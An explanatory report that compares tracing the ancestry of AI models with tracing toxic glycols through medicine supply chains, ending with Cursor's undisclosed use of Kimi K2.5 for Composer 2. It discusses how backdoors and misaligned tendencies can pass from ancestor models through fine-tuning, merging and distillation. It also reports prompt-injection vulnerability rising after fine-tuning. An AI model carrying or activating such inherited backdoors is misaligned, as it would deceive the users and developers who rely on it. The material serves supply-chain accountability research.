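# Tracing the hidden ancestors of AI models, with lessons from contaminated medicines

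## Suppliers behind suppliers, in medicines and in AI models

A pharmacist who sells a bottle of cough syrup knows which company made it, but probably not which company made the sweet liquid base or how many traders handled the drums it came in. Similarly, a firm that sells an AI coding assistant knows which model it downloaded or rents, but may not know which other models were used to train it. Customers usually know even less. For example, Cursor, which makes programming software, launched its coding model Composer 2 without naming the model it was built on.

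Few companies now build an AI product from scratch. One organisation trains a large model at great expense, others adapt it, and still others build the adapted version into software. Any of these steps can introduce a flaw, such as a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger) or a misaligned tendency (one that goes against what the developer or user intends). Finding the source means working out the model's lineage, which consists of its ancestors, or all the earlier models that shaped it, and the links between them.

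Drug regulators have faced a similar problem for much longer. *Contaminated Medicines and Integrity of the Pharmaceutical Excipients Supply Chain* (2025), a joint study by the UN's drugs and crime office (UNODC) and its health agency (WHO), lists at least 25 incidents since 1937 in which two toxic industrial chemicals got into syrups and other products, with over 1,300 reported deaths. Such cases are useful evidence of how tracing fails in practice, although AI models differ from chemicals and the comparison doesn't hold in several respects.

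### The tiers of a medicine and of an AI product

A medicine contains an active ingredient, which has the medical effect, and excipients, which are all the other ingredients, such as the liquid base of a syrup. Each has its own suppliers. The publication Think Global Health describes how the maker of the finished drug buys the active ingredient from another manufacturer, which buys its "key starting materials" from someone else. Grasa Mannino, Suryavanshi and colleagues call this environment "often opaque" in *Concentrated origins, widespread risk*, an analysis for the standards body US Pharmacopeia. It can still be mapped. Global health agencies have spent a decade mapping each step for HIV, malaria and tuberculosis medicines.

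The supply chain for excipients can be longer. Propylene glycol, a common syrup base, often starts as a petrochemical. A chemical plant turns it into an industrial grade for paints and resins and a purer, more expensive grade for medicines. Importers, brokers and traders may then buy and sell it in several countries, and repackers may transfer it from drums of about 215 kilograms into smaller containers with new labels. The finished-drug maker mixes the syrup, and distributors carry it to pharmacies. Each tier, or step in the chain, should pass on the certificate of analysis, which lists what a laboratory tested a batch for and what it found. UNODC and WHO found that regulators do not currently oversee the makers or distributors of high-risk excipients. The finished-drug maker is responsible for the medicine's safety, even though it may be several sales away from the chemical plant.

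*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain that starts with chip makers and cloud companies, followed by firms that supply and label data, developers of large general models, and finally application builders and their users. It calls one organisation upstream of another if the first provides inputs that materially enable the second's AI work, and it calls the second downstream.

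Four of these tiers matter most for tracing. A developer trains a base model. Someone, often at another company, adapts it by training it further. A host runs the adapted model on its own servers and lets other firms' software query it through a programming interface, so those firms never see the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. An application developer then adds instructions, filters and company data, and sells the product. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service chatbot for which one organisation provides the model, another hosts it and a third builds the application. Each organisation can generally see and control only its own part.

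The map by Cen and colleagues covers about 9,700 organisations, which an automated search found in more than 13,000 public documents. It is probably the widest view of the industry available, but it misses private deals, as its makers acknowledge. It also links organisations rather than models, so a buyer can learn that two companies have a partnership but not which model went into which product.

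### Two routes of inheritance

A model can inherit from an ancestor because someone copied its weights, or because the ancestor had a hand in its training data.

Weights commonly pass from one model to another in three ways. In fine-tuning, a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. In merging, a developer combines the weights of two or more models into one. In compression, a developer makes a model smaller and cheaper to run, most often by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. In *A First Look at Model Supply Chain*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted these operations among the 1.82 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, as of June 2025. Developers had declared about 541,000 of these models to be derived from another. Fine-tuning accounted for 79% of the derived models, quantisation for 19% and merging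 for 2%.

Many of these models are in turn used to build others. Chen and colleagues followed every path from an original base model to a final derivative and found an average length of six steps, with a maximum of 40. A typical model's ancestry is probably shorter than this average suggests, because a merged model has several parents and so lies on many paths. Merging dominates almost half of the paths, though it produces only 2% of derived models. Most families on the site have five or fewer members.

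Many experiments on inherited defects use a form of fine-tuning called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), introduced in *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021). It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains only two thin matrices, B and A. It then adds their scaled product to the original, giving W = W₀ + (α/r)BA, where α sets the strength of the change and the rank r is the inner dimension that B and A share. Keeping r small greatly reduces how many numbers must be trained. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) gives a figure of 37.7 million.

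In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that a trait passed from one model to another through training data when they trained a LoRA adapter, but disappeared when they trained all the weights instead.

Through the data route, one model can shape another without anyone copying its weights. The best-known form is distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. But a model can also shape training data without writing it. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) describes developers using models to read scanned documents, rewrite web pages, filter out unwanted text, and pick the better of two answers so that a new model learns to prefer it. The paper counts all of these as direct dependencies because each affects the final weights. It counts a model that only helped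 developers choose between designs, for instance by scoring test results, as an indirect dependency.

This route is much harder to see. Adhikesaven and colleagues point out that filtering, rewriting and judging leave little or no trace in a model's weights, so an outsider may be unable to detect them without disclosure. Disclosure is also patchy. Hugging Face's form for declaring a parent model lists fine-tuning, adapters, merging and quantisation, but it had no option for distillation when Chen and colleagues studied it.

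### What an investigator wants to know, and the evidence available

Three questions need separate answers: which models a model descends from, whether it inherited a particular defect from one of them, and whether anyone can do anything about it. A company might be certain that its product descends from a model with a backdoor but not know whether the backdoor survived two rounds of further training. Or it might find the backdoor in its own product but be unable to remove it because it rents the model and cannot change the weights.

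Even a company that holds a model's weights may have inherited limits it cannot remove. For *AI Supply Chains* (2025), Hopkins, Cen and colleagues trained more than 10,000 image classifiers to recognise birds, starting from base models trained under various fairness constraints. Further training could undo a constraint, but the stronger the constraint had been, the worse the trade-off between accuracy and fairness that the later developer faced. These were small models trained on one dataset, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models. Still, the finding suggests that being able to retrain a model is a poor reason for not asking about its ancestors.

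Declared records are the easiest evidence on ancestry to obtain. In medicine they are labels, batch records and certificates of analysis, and in AI they are technical reports and model cards, the descriptive pages published with a model. These records are often correct, and the problem is mainly missing information. Chen and colleagues checked 378 popular text-generating models by hand. When developers declared a parent model, they were right 97% of the time. But 201 models had no declared parent, and 79 of those were in fact derived from another model, so about a third of the derived models in the sample had no recorded origin. Some of these omissions are oversights. Google's own gemma-2b-it, for example, had no link to the model it came from. Medicine has a worse problem, since UNODC and WHO found altered or falsified certificates.

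Tests on the product do not depend on anyone's honesty. A laboratory can measure a contaminant in a syrup, and a researcher can use an ancestry test, which compares two models' weights or answers, to estimate whether one descends from the other. Researchers can also test directly for a defect, whatever its origin, but a test finds only what its designer thought to look for.

Traceback starts only after a product has hurt someone, and works backwards through its suppliers. With contaminated syrups, it has often begun when doctors noticed several children with acute kidney injury at the same hospital within a short time. UNODC and WHO note that if distributors spread a batch over a wide area, the cases may never look like a cluster. AI failures would probably be even harder to connect, because users of a single base model are scattered across thousands of applications with different names.

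### How information degrades along the chain

In a study at the 2025 AIES conference on AI and ethics, Hopkins and colleagues asked how much good information would reach the end of a supply chain if every company in it were honest and told its customers what it knew. Their results were not encouraging.

Their example is a hiring tool. One company's software turns a scanned CV into text, a second company's extracts the relevant facts, a third's estimates the candidate's quality, and the employer's own tool makes a recommendation. The employer must explain each decision. A standard way to do this is to change the inputs slightly, measure how the score changes, and fit a straight-line approximation, which gives a weight for each feature of the application. A company that owned the whole chain could do this from end to end, but the employer would have to query every supplier's model hundreds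 or thousands of times per applicant, which would cost too much. Instead, it uses the chain rule from calculus to combine its suppliers' explanations with its own.

Each supplier's explanation is an estimate with some error in it, and combining them means multiplying. For a straight chain of d models, Hopkins and colleagues proved that the expected squared error of the final explanation is at most

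C₃^(d−1) × E + C₄ × (1 + C₃ + C₃² + … + C₃^(d−2)),

where E is the error in the explanation at the top of the chain, and the constants C₃ and C₄ depend on the noise in each estimate and on how strongly the models respond to their inputs. If C₃ is greater than 1, the bound grows exponentially with the length of the chain. They also showed that the bound is tight, so a cleverer proof would not make the problem go away.

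They then simulated chains of different lengths, in which each model drew on one or several suppliers. They used small neural networks and synthetic data with 12 features, and ran 50 trials with 100 cases in each. The combined explanation agreed less with the end-to-end one as the chains got longer or wider. An applicant who followed the combined explanation would also have had to change more to reverse a rejection than one who followed the end-to-end explanation.

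The theorem is about numerical estimates, so it doesn't directly cover the tracing of an ancestor's name. A name can pass through ten companies unchanged, or the second company can leave it out. Hopkins and colleagues say their result implies that information of any kind needs care as it moves along a chain, which seems sensible but goes further than the proof. The result bears more on explaining how an upstream model affected a product than on identifying that model. For identification, their simpler observation matters more: a developer typically knows its direct suppliers, sometimes knows their suppliers, and rarely knows the rest. If the same dataset went into both the base model and the fine-tuning data, the developer at the end of the chain has no reason to check for the overconfidence that may result.

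### Where the comparison with medicines breaks down

The harm a contaminant does depends on the amount. Most regulators tolerate up to 0.10% of the two toxic chemicals in a finished medicine because they consider traces relatively safe. Mixing a drum of contaminated propylene glycol with clean material also dilutes the contaminant, and the contamination ends once patients have taken the last bottle made from that drum.

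A model does not run out, because anyone can copy its weights exactly, any number of times, without changing the original. Chen and colleagues counted 32,497 models on Hugging Face that declared a direct link to a single small model, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-0.5B. Merging a model with others does not reliably dilute its faults either. In the merged models that Chen and colleagues tested, rates of invented content and of vulnerability to attack tended to be close to those of the best or worst parent, and were seldom near the parents' average. They examined only eight merges, and none of their measures tested for backdoors, so the results give reason to doubt the dilution analogy but do not yet establish a rule about merging.

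Training also alters what a model inherits, whereas a toxic chemical stays the same from the drum to the bottle. Chen and colleagues compared base models with their fine-tuned descendants on prompt injection, an attack in which text planted in the input overrides the user's instructions. Among 19 pairs where the developer had retrained all the weights, the attack's success rate typically rose by 16 to 36 percentage points. Among 16 pairs where the developer had trained only a small add-on, such as a LoRA adapter, the median change was zero, with a few outliers. The pairs involved different models and developers, so the training method may not explain the whole gap. Still, a descendant can be worse than its ancestor, and a fault in the product may not have come from upstream.

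A chemist can also separate a syrup into its components and name them. Hopkins and colleagues compare an AI model to a "blended soup", in which different combinations of ancestors could in principle have produced the same behaviour. In those cases, behavioural tests alone cannot distinguish the possible lineages. AI supply chains can also loop back on themselves, as when a model writes articles that its developer later collects from the web to train the next version.

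A researcher with an exact copy of a suspect ancestor model can repeat a test years later, while a drug investigator has to hope that somebody kept a sample. But copies of models disappear too. Chen and colleagues found that over 17 weeks in 2025, developers deleted an average of 127 base models a week from Hugging Face, leaving about 528 downstream models a week that nobody could trace.

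## Toxic cough syrup and the certificates that hid its source

Factories use diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol to make antifreeze, brake fluid and paint. Both are colourless, sweet liquids with no smell, so a trader can easily pass them off as glycerine or propylene glycol, the safe liquids that form the base of many syrups. They can also be much cheaper. In China in the mid-2000s, diethylene glycol cost 6,000 to 7,000 yuan a ton and the pharmaceutical-grade alternative cost 15,000, according to a New York Times investigation (Bogdanich and Hooker, 2007). Which of the two poisons is used seems to depend on price. By early 2025 diethylene glycol cost nearly as much as pharmaceutical-grade propylene glycol, but ethylene glycol cost about half as much and had become the more common contaminant.

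Traces of both chemicals can form by accident when a factory makes the safe liquids. One manufacturer told UNODC and WHO that it typically finds about 0.008%, but the syrups that killed people have often contained 8% to 35%. In *Medication-associated diethylene glycol mass poisoning*, Schier, Rubin and colleagues (2009) searched the literature extensively and found no production method that would explain the poisonings. They concluded that somebody had most likely deceived the buyers, probably for money.

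At least 25 recorded incidents have caused over 1,300 deaths. The first was in the United States in 1937, when a company used diethylene glycol as the solvent for a new drug without checking whether it was toxic, and 105 people died. Between October 2022 and October 2024 the WHO issued nine alerts about contaminated syrups or ingredients, and four of those incidents killed over 300 people in total. The true death toll since 1937 is probably much higher. The official list has 339 deaths for Bangladesh in the early 1990s, but a paediatrician who investigated that epidemic told Bogdanich and Hooker that the amount of medicine sold implied thousands.

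### Panama, tier by tier

In 2006 a government laboratory in Panama mixed contaminated glycerine into about 260,000 bottles of cough and cold medicine. The glycerine had arrived in 46 drums, which Bogdanich and Hooker traced through shipping records and interviews to a small brick building near the Yangtze delta.

The building belonged to the Taixing Glycerine Factory, which had no authorisation to make pharmaceutical ingredients and said it made only industrial glycerine. Its certificate of analysis nevertheless gave a purity of 99.5%. The shipping documents called the product "TD" glycerine. A former salesman said the letters stood for *tidai*, Chinese for "substitute", though Spanish officials had thought they referred to a manufacturing process and Chinese inspectors had thought they referred to a secret formula. A Chinese investigator also told the reporters that the factory bought its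 diethylene glycol from the same manufacturer as Wang Guiping, a former tailor whose fake propylene glycol killed at least 14 hospital patients in Guangzhou that spring. The two poisonings, on different continents, therefore had a common source further up the supply chain, which neither country could have identified from its own records.

The first buyer was CNSC Fortune Way, a state-owned trading company in Beijing. It translated the certificate into English and replaced the factory's name at the top with its own. In September 2003 the drums reached Rasfer International, a trader in Barcelona, which copied the analysis and added its own logo. By then the certificate showed the factory's purity figure under the name of a company that had neither made nor tested the liquid.

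Rasfer paid $9,900 for the drums and sold them for $11,322, a margin of about $31 a drum. A trader who makes so little on each sale has good reason to hide its supplier, because a customer who learns the factory's name can buy from it directly next time.

The next owner was Medicom, a broker in Panama. It stored the drums for more than two years, past their expiry date, and then changed the date without testing the contents. The last buyer was the government laboratory. Schier and colleagues photographed one of the drums and found three labels from different companies. One was marked only "Glycerine", another was marked "glycerina pura" (pure glycerine), and the third gave no purity.

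When the scandal broke, each company could blame somebody else. In The Tico Times' *China blames Panamanian importer for poison medicine* (2007), a Chinese deputy minister argued that e-mails between the two traders made clear that China did not allow TD glycerine in medicines. Rasfer replied that Medicom had asked for "the cheapest pure glycerin" and that Fortune Way had certified the glycerin as 99.5% pure.

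None of this paperwork was unusual. Ten years earlier, when contaminated glycerine killed at least 88 children in Haiti, investigators from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that traders had removed the glycerine's origin from documents and containers. One trader called the practice "neutralization". The FDA needed about 18 months to get inside the suspected factory in China, and by then the plant had stopped making glycerine and had no records to inspect. The traceback was still worth doing, because along the way an investigator found 66 more contaminated barrels in a warehouse near Rotterdam.

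### How doctors found the syrup

In September 2006, doctors at Panama City's main public hospital saw eight apparent cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, in two weeks, about as many as they would normally see in a year. Investigators first suspected lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug that about half the patients had taken, but tests ruled it out.

The connection was indirect, because lisinopril often causes a dry cough and patients were taking the government's syrup to relieve it. Many had forgotten taking it, and about a quarter of those affected denied having taken any cough syrup. The best clue came from a man who developed the illness while in hospital for a heart attack, so doctors knew which medicines he had received. On 11 October a US government laboratory reported finding diethylene glycol in the syrup.

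Nobody knows how many people the syrup killed. In May 2007 Bogdanich and Hooker wrote that families had reported 365 deaths, of which officials had confirmed 100. Two months later Ang (2007) reported at least 94 deaths in *China Closes Firms Over Tainted Products*. UNODC and WHO now put the number at 291 and suspect there were more. Families had buried many victims before anyone knew the cause, and the chemical is hard to detect in a decomposing body.

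### What a single test would have shown

Laboratories measured about 22% diethylene glycol in the glycerine and 8% in the syrup, which suggests that glycerine made up a little over a third of the syrup (8 ÷ 22 ≈ 0.36). The glycerine contained about 220 times the usual limit of 0.1%, and the syrup 80 times. Dilution could not realistically have brought the syrup within the limit, because the glycerine would have had to make up less than half a percent of it (0.1 ÷ 22 ≈ 0.0045).

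In 2023 the WHO published a cheap screening method that misses contamination below 0.2%. The Panamanian glycerine contained 110 times that amount, so the two traders, the broker and the laboratory could each have caught it with a test no more sensitive than this.

Only the right test would have caught the problem, though. UNODC and WHO write that the laboratory did not test the glycerine's identity or purity. But Schier and colleagues, who took part in the field investigation, report that local staff did run basic checks, such as specific gravity (density relative to water), and that the results looked like glycerine. Their account is probably better informed. It is also more worrying, because it means a laboratory could test the drums and still pass them.

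The liquid contained less than 1% glycerine, and over half of it was sorbitol, a sweetener. Diethylene glycol is less dense than glycerine and sorbitol is denser, so a mixture of the two can have about the same density as glycerine. Schier and colleagues suspected that somebody designed the mixture to pass simple checks, though they had no proof. They found similar additives in the Haitian glycerine.

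The US Pharmacopeia's standard for glycerine already included a specific test for diethylene glycol, but companies seldom ran it because the standard treated the chemical as an impurity. After the poisonings in Panama, the FDA asked for the standard to make the absence of diethylene glycol part of the definition of glycerine, so that manufacturers supplying the US market would have to test every shipment. The FDA also issued guidance warning drug makers, pharmacies, repackers and suppliers about the danger. The contaminated heparin of 2008 was a harder problem because nobody had thought to look for the contaminant.

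### Where the tracebacks of 2022 ended

Between July and September 2022, 66 children in The Gambia, most of them under two, died of kidney failure after taking Indian-made syrups. Doctors at a teaching hospital noticed the unusual number of cases. The Gambia had no laboratory that could test medicines, so laboratories in Ghana, France and Switzerland tested the syrups and found high levels of both chemicals. *Causes and risk factors for an acute kidney injury outbreak among children* found higher odds of kidney injury among children who had taken any of four named syrups than among those who had not. This supported the earlier conclusion of Bastani, Jammeh and colleagues (2023) in *Acute Kidney Injury Among Children Likely Associated with Diethylene Glycol–Contaminated Medications*.

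Thakur reported in India's Tribune newspaper that the manufacturer, Maiden Pharmaceuticals, had bought its propylene glycol from a Delhi trader, Goel Pharma Chem. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, India's drug regulator told the WHO that records listed the liquid as an import from SKC, a large South Korean manufacturer. But UNODC and WHO report that the manufacturer on record denies supplying either the trader or Maiden. If the denial is true, the records were wrong or somebody had put a false origin on the drums. The published evidence doesn't settle which, so the liquid can't be traced further.

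Other evidence is also in dispute. Thakur's *Spurious drugs* describes a notice from the state regulator suggesting that Maiden had forged its own test reports on raw materials, including propylene glycol. Indian government tests of syrup samples then contradicted the WHO's findings. According to NDTV's *No Proof Against Us*, an investigator was examining a complaint that somebody had bribed a state official to switch the samples. Maiden denied the allegation. A laboratory result is strong evidence about the sample tested, but someone must also show that the sample came from the syrup in question.

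The Gambian government searched house to house for the syrups, and new cases stopped after the recall. But customs officers in Senegal later seized recalled syrup that smugglers had taken out of The Gambia, presumably so its owners would not lose their money.

In Uzbekistan, 68 people, mainly children, died in a separate poisoning that began in late 2022. Toxic chemicals made up 17% to 31% of two syrups imported from India. Their manufacturer had bought propylene glycol from a distributor that said it did not know the liquid was for medicines. In this case, the importer had also corrupted later checks, including by paying an official a $33,000 bribe to avoid scrutiny of the product.

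Indonesian investigators got further, tracing the chemicals to a local businessman whose company had struggled during the pandemic. After reading about The Gambia, they had contacted the WHO and Gambian doctors and tested patients' syrups. The businessman had sold industrial ethylene glycol as pharmaceutical-grade propylene glycol. He used a logo downloaded from a global chemical company's website to make the drums look as if they came from its plant in Thailand. A distributor then certified the liquid as fit for medicines without testing it, and a third supplier bought it in good faith. Six manufacturers put contaminated ingredients into their syrups, and about 200 people died.

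Much of the difference probably arose because the relabelling happened inside Indonesia, where police could question the suppliers without asking a foreign government for help.

### The drums in Pakistan

In February 2025 researchers for UNODC and WHO spent two weeks in Pakistan, where contaminated ingredients had turned up in large numbers but caused no recorded deaths. The Gambia had started checking imported syrups after its own disaster, and found one from Pakistan with 1.86% ethylene glycol. Later in 2023 the Maldives found five more contaminated batches with a new screening method. Pakistan's regulator then told manufacturers to test their ingredients, and let smaller companies send samples to a government laboratory because they could not afford the equipment.

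The extra testing uncovered a trade in falsely labelled drums. In 12 alerts from January 2024, the regulator listed 16 batches of glycerine, sorbitol and propylene glycol that appeared to come from six manufacturers in six countries. At least 12 of the batches had falsified labels. Some of these labels were careful imitations with barcodes, and some carried genuine batch numbers. Measured ethylene glycol contamination ranged from 0.16%, just over the limit, to 91.4%.

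Traders advertised the drums in social media groups, then moved the conversation to encrypted messages. During the field study, the regulator posed as a customer and ordered two drums from one trader. The driver led officials to a storage site with four more, making 1,290 kilograms in all. Tests found that the contents were about 91% ethylene glycol. The site was a staging point, which kept the driver from learning where the main store was. The order book was in code, so officials could not tell from it which companies had already bought from the same source.

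Some fraudsters may not even need to print a label, because medicine makers sell their empty drums, often with the original labels still on, and anyone can refill them. One glycerine manufacturer prints its label directly onto the plastic, which makes it hard for customers to remove. Legitimate paperwork was often no better for tracing a drum, because invoices, where they existed, left out the batch numbers needed to match it to its source.

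One authorised distributor showed that tighter control is possible. Its contract allows sales only to end users, and the manufacturer seals each drum and adds a code that staff scan at every step.

### India in 2025

In October 2025 the WHO issued another alert, this time about syrups that had poisoned children in India. Most of the deaths were among children under five in the state of Madhya Pradesh, and the main suspect was Coldrif, made by Sresan Pharmaceuticals, according to *WHO raises alert over DEG contaminated cough syrup*, published by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Indian authorities also recalled another company's syrup after reports of illness, but tests found neither toxic chemical in it.

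More than a year later, reported death tolls still differ. Kumar (2026), in a Hindi report for the newspaper Jagran on the refusal of bail to Sresan's owner, gives 25. Hindustan Times' *SC rejects bail plea of doctor accused of prescribing cough syrup* (2026) gives 26, and Pahwa (2026), in *MP High Court Denies Bail To Medicine Manufacturer In Coldrif Cough Syrup*, gives 30.

The latest court reports still point to diethylene glycol as the cause, and the trail to its supplier looks shorter than in The Gambia. Pahwa (2026), in *Coldriff Cough Syrup Deaths*, identifies one of the accused as the registered proprietor of a firm that supplied the chemical. The bail rulings do not decide whether Sresan knew what it was buying or whether the supplier sold it under another name. A trial would have to settle those questions before anyone could say whether the case involved fraud, neglect or both.

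### Who faced prosecution

| Case | Convicted or accused | Beyond reach, or not convicted over the deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Panama, 2006 | Panamanian broker: five years. Laboratory head, storekeeper and two supervising officials: 12 months each | Chinese factory and trader: no criminal case. Spanish trader: case dismissed |
| The Gambia, 2022 | Nobody, as of July 2025 | Maiden's two owners received prison sentences over a different case, involving exports to Vietnam |
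| Indonesia, 2022 | Four people at two suppliers: 10 years each. Chief executive and three others at one medicine maker: two years each | The supplier that bought in good faith |
| Uzbekistan, 2022 | 23 people, including 19 officials: up to 20 years | Indian manufacturer's two owners: arrested in the United Arab Emirates, then released. Charges pending in India |
| India, 2025 | Sresan's owner and a prescribing doctor: bail refused. Chemical supplier and a sales representative: on bail | Courts have yet to decide |

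Courts have mostly punished people in the country where patients died. The company that first sold the poison was often in another country, where sometimes no agency accepted responsibility for it. In the Panama case, China's drug regulator decided it had no power over the Taixing factory because the factory had no licence to make medicines, and it reached a similar conclusion about Fortune Way, which it considered an exporter rather than a drug company. When Bogdanich and Hooker approached the agency that was supposed to have taken over, its local director had not heard of any investigation. China closed the factory in July 2007, as Ang reported, but that was an administrative penalty.

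India had a similar gap. Maiden made the syrups it sent to The Gambia for export only, so they faced lighter oversight than medicines sold in India. India now requires tests on syrups before export. *Killer cough syrups, zero accountability* (Goyal and Raju, 2026) examined three Indian drug companies and found a wider pattern of legal loopholes and delays in holding anyone accountable.

### Separating fraud from failure to test

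Someone who puts a false label on a drum commits fraud. A medicine maker who uses the contents in a syrup may not know that anything is wrong, but has a duty to check. Courts have treated the two differently, as the Indonesian sentences show. In China, Wang Guiping, the former tailor, received life imprisonment, while five managers and staff at the company that used his liquid received four to seven years.

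The line is not always clear. Staff at that company did run a basic test on Wang's liquid, saw that the results were inconsistent, and then wrote a false certificate passing it, allegedly to keep production on schedule. The traders who replaced a supplier's name on a certificate are also hard to classify. They may have believed the purity figure, and hiding a supplier is common practice, but the name they removed would have let a buyer discover that the factory was not authorised to make pharmaceutical ingredients.

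Testing probably matters more for prevention than catching fraudsters. A manufacturer that tests for the two chemicals can reject a bad drum without knowing who lied about it or where. UNODC and WHO recommend testing every batch of high-risk excipients, and every drum if it came from anyone other than the original manufacturer or its authorised distributor. They want regulators to treat a failure to test as a critical violation. They also say outside laboratories should be legally required to report contamination they find when testing for clients, so that a company cannot quietly return a toxic drum to the market.

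Cost is still an obstacle because the most accurate test needs expensive equipment. Shared laboratories like Pakistan's are one answer, and cheap field tests like the one described in *Rapid screening of ethylene glycol and diethylene glycol in raw materials* are another.

Testing alone would not show where the other drums from the same source went. To help trace them, UNODC and WHO recommend that certificates name the original manufacturer and every intermediary, that regulators license brokers and repackers, and that medicine makers deface the labels on empty drums. They also recommend applying the same rules to export-only medicines as to those sold domestically.

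Much of this advice is old. In February 1997, soon after the Haitian deaths and nine years before Panama's, a workshop in Washington asked for certificates that buyers could trace through every intermediary. In 2003 the WHO published a certification scheme for ingredients, but few governments showed interest and it never fully came into use, perhaps because it demanded too much of poorly funded regulators. The WHO is now consulting on a simpler version.

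## Cursor's Composer 2 and the base model it did not name

The traders who handled Panama's glycerine took the factory's name off its certificate, so the buyer could not know who had made it. The Composer 2 case was much milder, because Cursor knew which model it had started from and nobody has shown that the model harmed users. But Cursor left the model's name out of its announcement, and a user found it by chance.

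### How the name came out

On 19 March 2026, Cursor launched Composer 2, a model that writes and edits code inside Cursor's own software. It scored well on programming tests and cost 50 cents per million tokens (word fragments) of input, a tenth of what Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.6. Cursor's announcement, *Introducing Composer 2* (2026), credited the model's improvement to "our first continued pretraining run". A specialist would have understood that Cursor had continued training an existing model, but Cursor didn't name that model or its maker in the post.

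Within about a day, a user experimenting with the Cursor setting that specifies the web address for requests to OpenAI's models saw the internal model name "accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Anysphere is the company that makes Cursor. "Kimi-k2p5" points to Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and "rl" stands for reinforcement learning. "0317" looks like a date, 17 March, and "s515" looks like a training step.

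Moonshot soon confirmed the connection in a statement on 20 March. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced the statement, in which Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation". Moonshot added that Cursor used the model through a platform run by Fireworks AI, under "an authorized commercial partnership".

Cursor gave its account in stages. According to a personal blog post, *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, Cursor's Lee Robinson at first confirmed only that the model had an open-source base, then named Kimi K2.5 after people kept asking. In The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss" and promised to correct it for the next model. The Decoder credits the discovery to Moonshot's employees rather than to a user. The employees may well have looked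 into the model too, but Willison describes Moonshot's statement as a response to reports already circulating.

When Cursor released the first Composer model in October 2025, Willison noticed that the company had not said whether it had trained the model from scratch. Someone asked Sasha Rush, a Cursor researcher, directly whether Composer was a fine-tuned open-source model. Rush replied that the company's main focus was on reinforcement learning, which didn't answer the question. Five months later, an internal label revealed what Composer 2 was built on. If Cursor had chosen a neutral label, outsiders would probably have needed an ancestry test to identify the base.

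### From Moonshot to Cursor's users

Moonshot is at the top of the known chain. It developed Kimi K2, built K2.5 from it, and published the weights of both. Fireworks AI, which runs models on its servers for other companies, gave Cursor commercial access to K2.5. Cursor trained the model further and sold the result under its own name. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, reported that Cursor had more than a million daily users and about 50,000 business customers. Many of them write software for their own customers, who are one tier further downstream and may never have heard of Cursor or Moonshot.

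Fireworks also took part in the training. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Fireworks ran copies of the model as they attempted practice tasks. Cursor's machines used the results to update the weights, then sent the changes back to Fireworks after every step. In a conversation published by Sequoia Capital, Federico Cassano of Cursor and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks said they had started from an open model instead of training one from scratch because it got a useful product to customers sooner.

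Cursor could have named Moonshot in a single sentence, whereas Panama's laboratory never received the factory's name. Cursor's customers could have learned the base model's origin from the company they were already paying, without a traceback through several countries.

### What Cursor added

Cursor named the base model and explained its choice in the technical report it published after the controversy. It had compared candidates on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, how much they knew about programming, how well they tracked a program's state, and how efficiently they ran. It picked Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for each token.

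Cursor then trained it in two phases. In the first, continued pretraining, Cursor resumed the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, this time using mostly code. Most of this data came in sequences of about 32,000 tokens. A shorter stage extended the sequences to 256,000 tokens so the model could handle large projects, and Cursor then briefly fine-tuned the model on coding tasks.

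The other phase was reinforcement learning. The model attempted each task several times in a close copy of Cursor's software, and the training process scored the attempts and adjusted the weights to make better attempts more likely. Most of the score depended on code quality, but Cursor added rewards for good communication and penalties for bad habits, such as making a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. Cursor updated all the model's weights rather than training a LoRA adapter.

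At one point during this training, the model began to leave long passages of its reasoning in code comments, and Cursor added rewards to correct such behaviour. A customer who noticed a habit like that in the finished product might have blamed Moonshot once its role was known, even though Cursor's own training had caused it.

According to the report, Cursor also tried out its training method on Qwen3-Coder-30B, a smaller Alibaba model, to check whether better pretraining led to better results after reinforcement learning. Adhikesaven and colleagues would call this an indirect dependency.

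### Why a quarter of the compute is not a quarter of the behaviour

Robinson said that only about a quarter of the compute, meaning the total calculation used in training, came from the base model, and the rest from Cursor's own training. The Decoder reported this as a quarter of the pretraining, which is a different claim. Robinson probably meant compute, because Cursor later used the same measure for Composer 2.5. Cursor says on its *Composer* product page that 85% of Composer 2.5's compute went into its own additional training, which leaves 15% for the base.

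Those two figures show why the base's share of compute is a poor measure of inheritance. Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi K2.5 weights, made by Moonshot. If training the base took one unit of compute, then Composer 2 took about four units in total, of which Cursor added three. Composer 2.5 took about 6.7 (1 ÷ 0.15), of which Cursor added 5.7. The base's share fell from 25% to 15% because Cursor added more training, and that drop is little guide to how much of Kimi K2.5 survived in either model.

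Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse, because much of its compute goes into generating attempts, and a long attempt may teach the model very little. According to the technical report, the weight changes at each step were small enough to compress to "a handful of gigabytes", while the full model would take up about 520 gigabytes even at four bits per weight. Small steps don't prove that Composer 2 stayed close to its base, since the changes from many steps can add up and continued pretraining had already altered the weights.

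Test scores are more useful, but they measure only programming ability. Cursor ran both models in its own software on CursorBench, which it built from its engineers' work, and on the public tests SWE-bench Multilingual and Terminal-Bench.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Base score as a share of Composer 2's |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | 59% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 88% |
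| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 77% |

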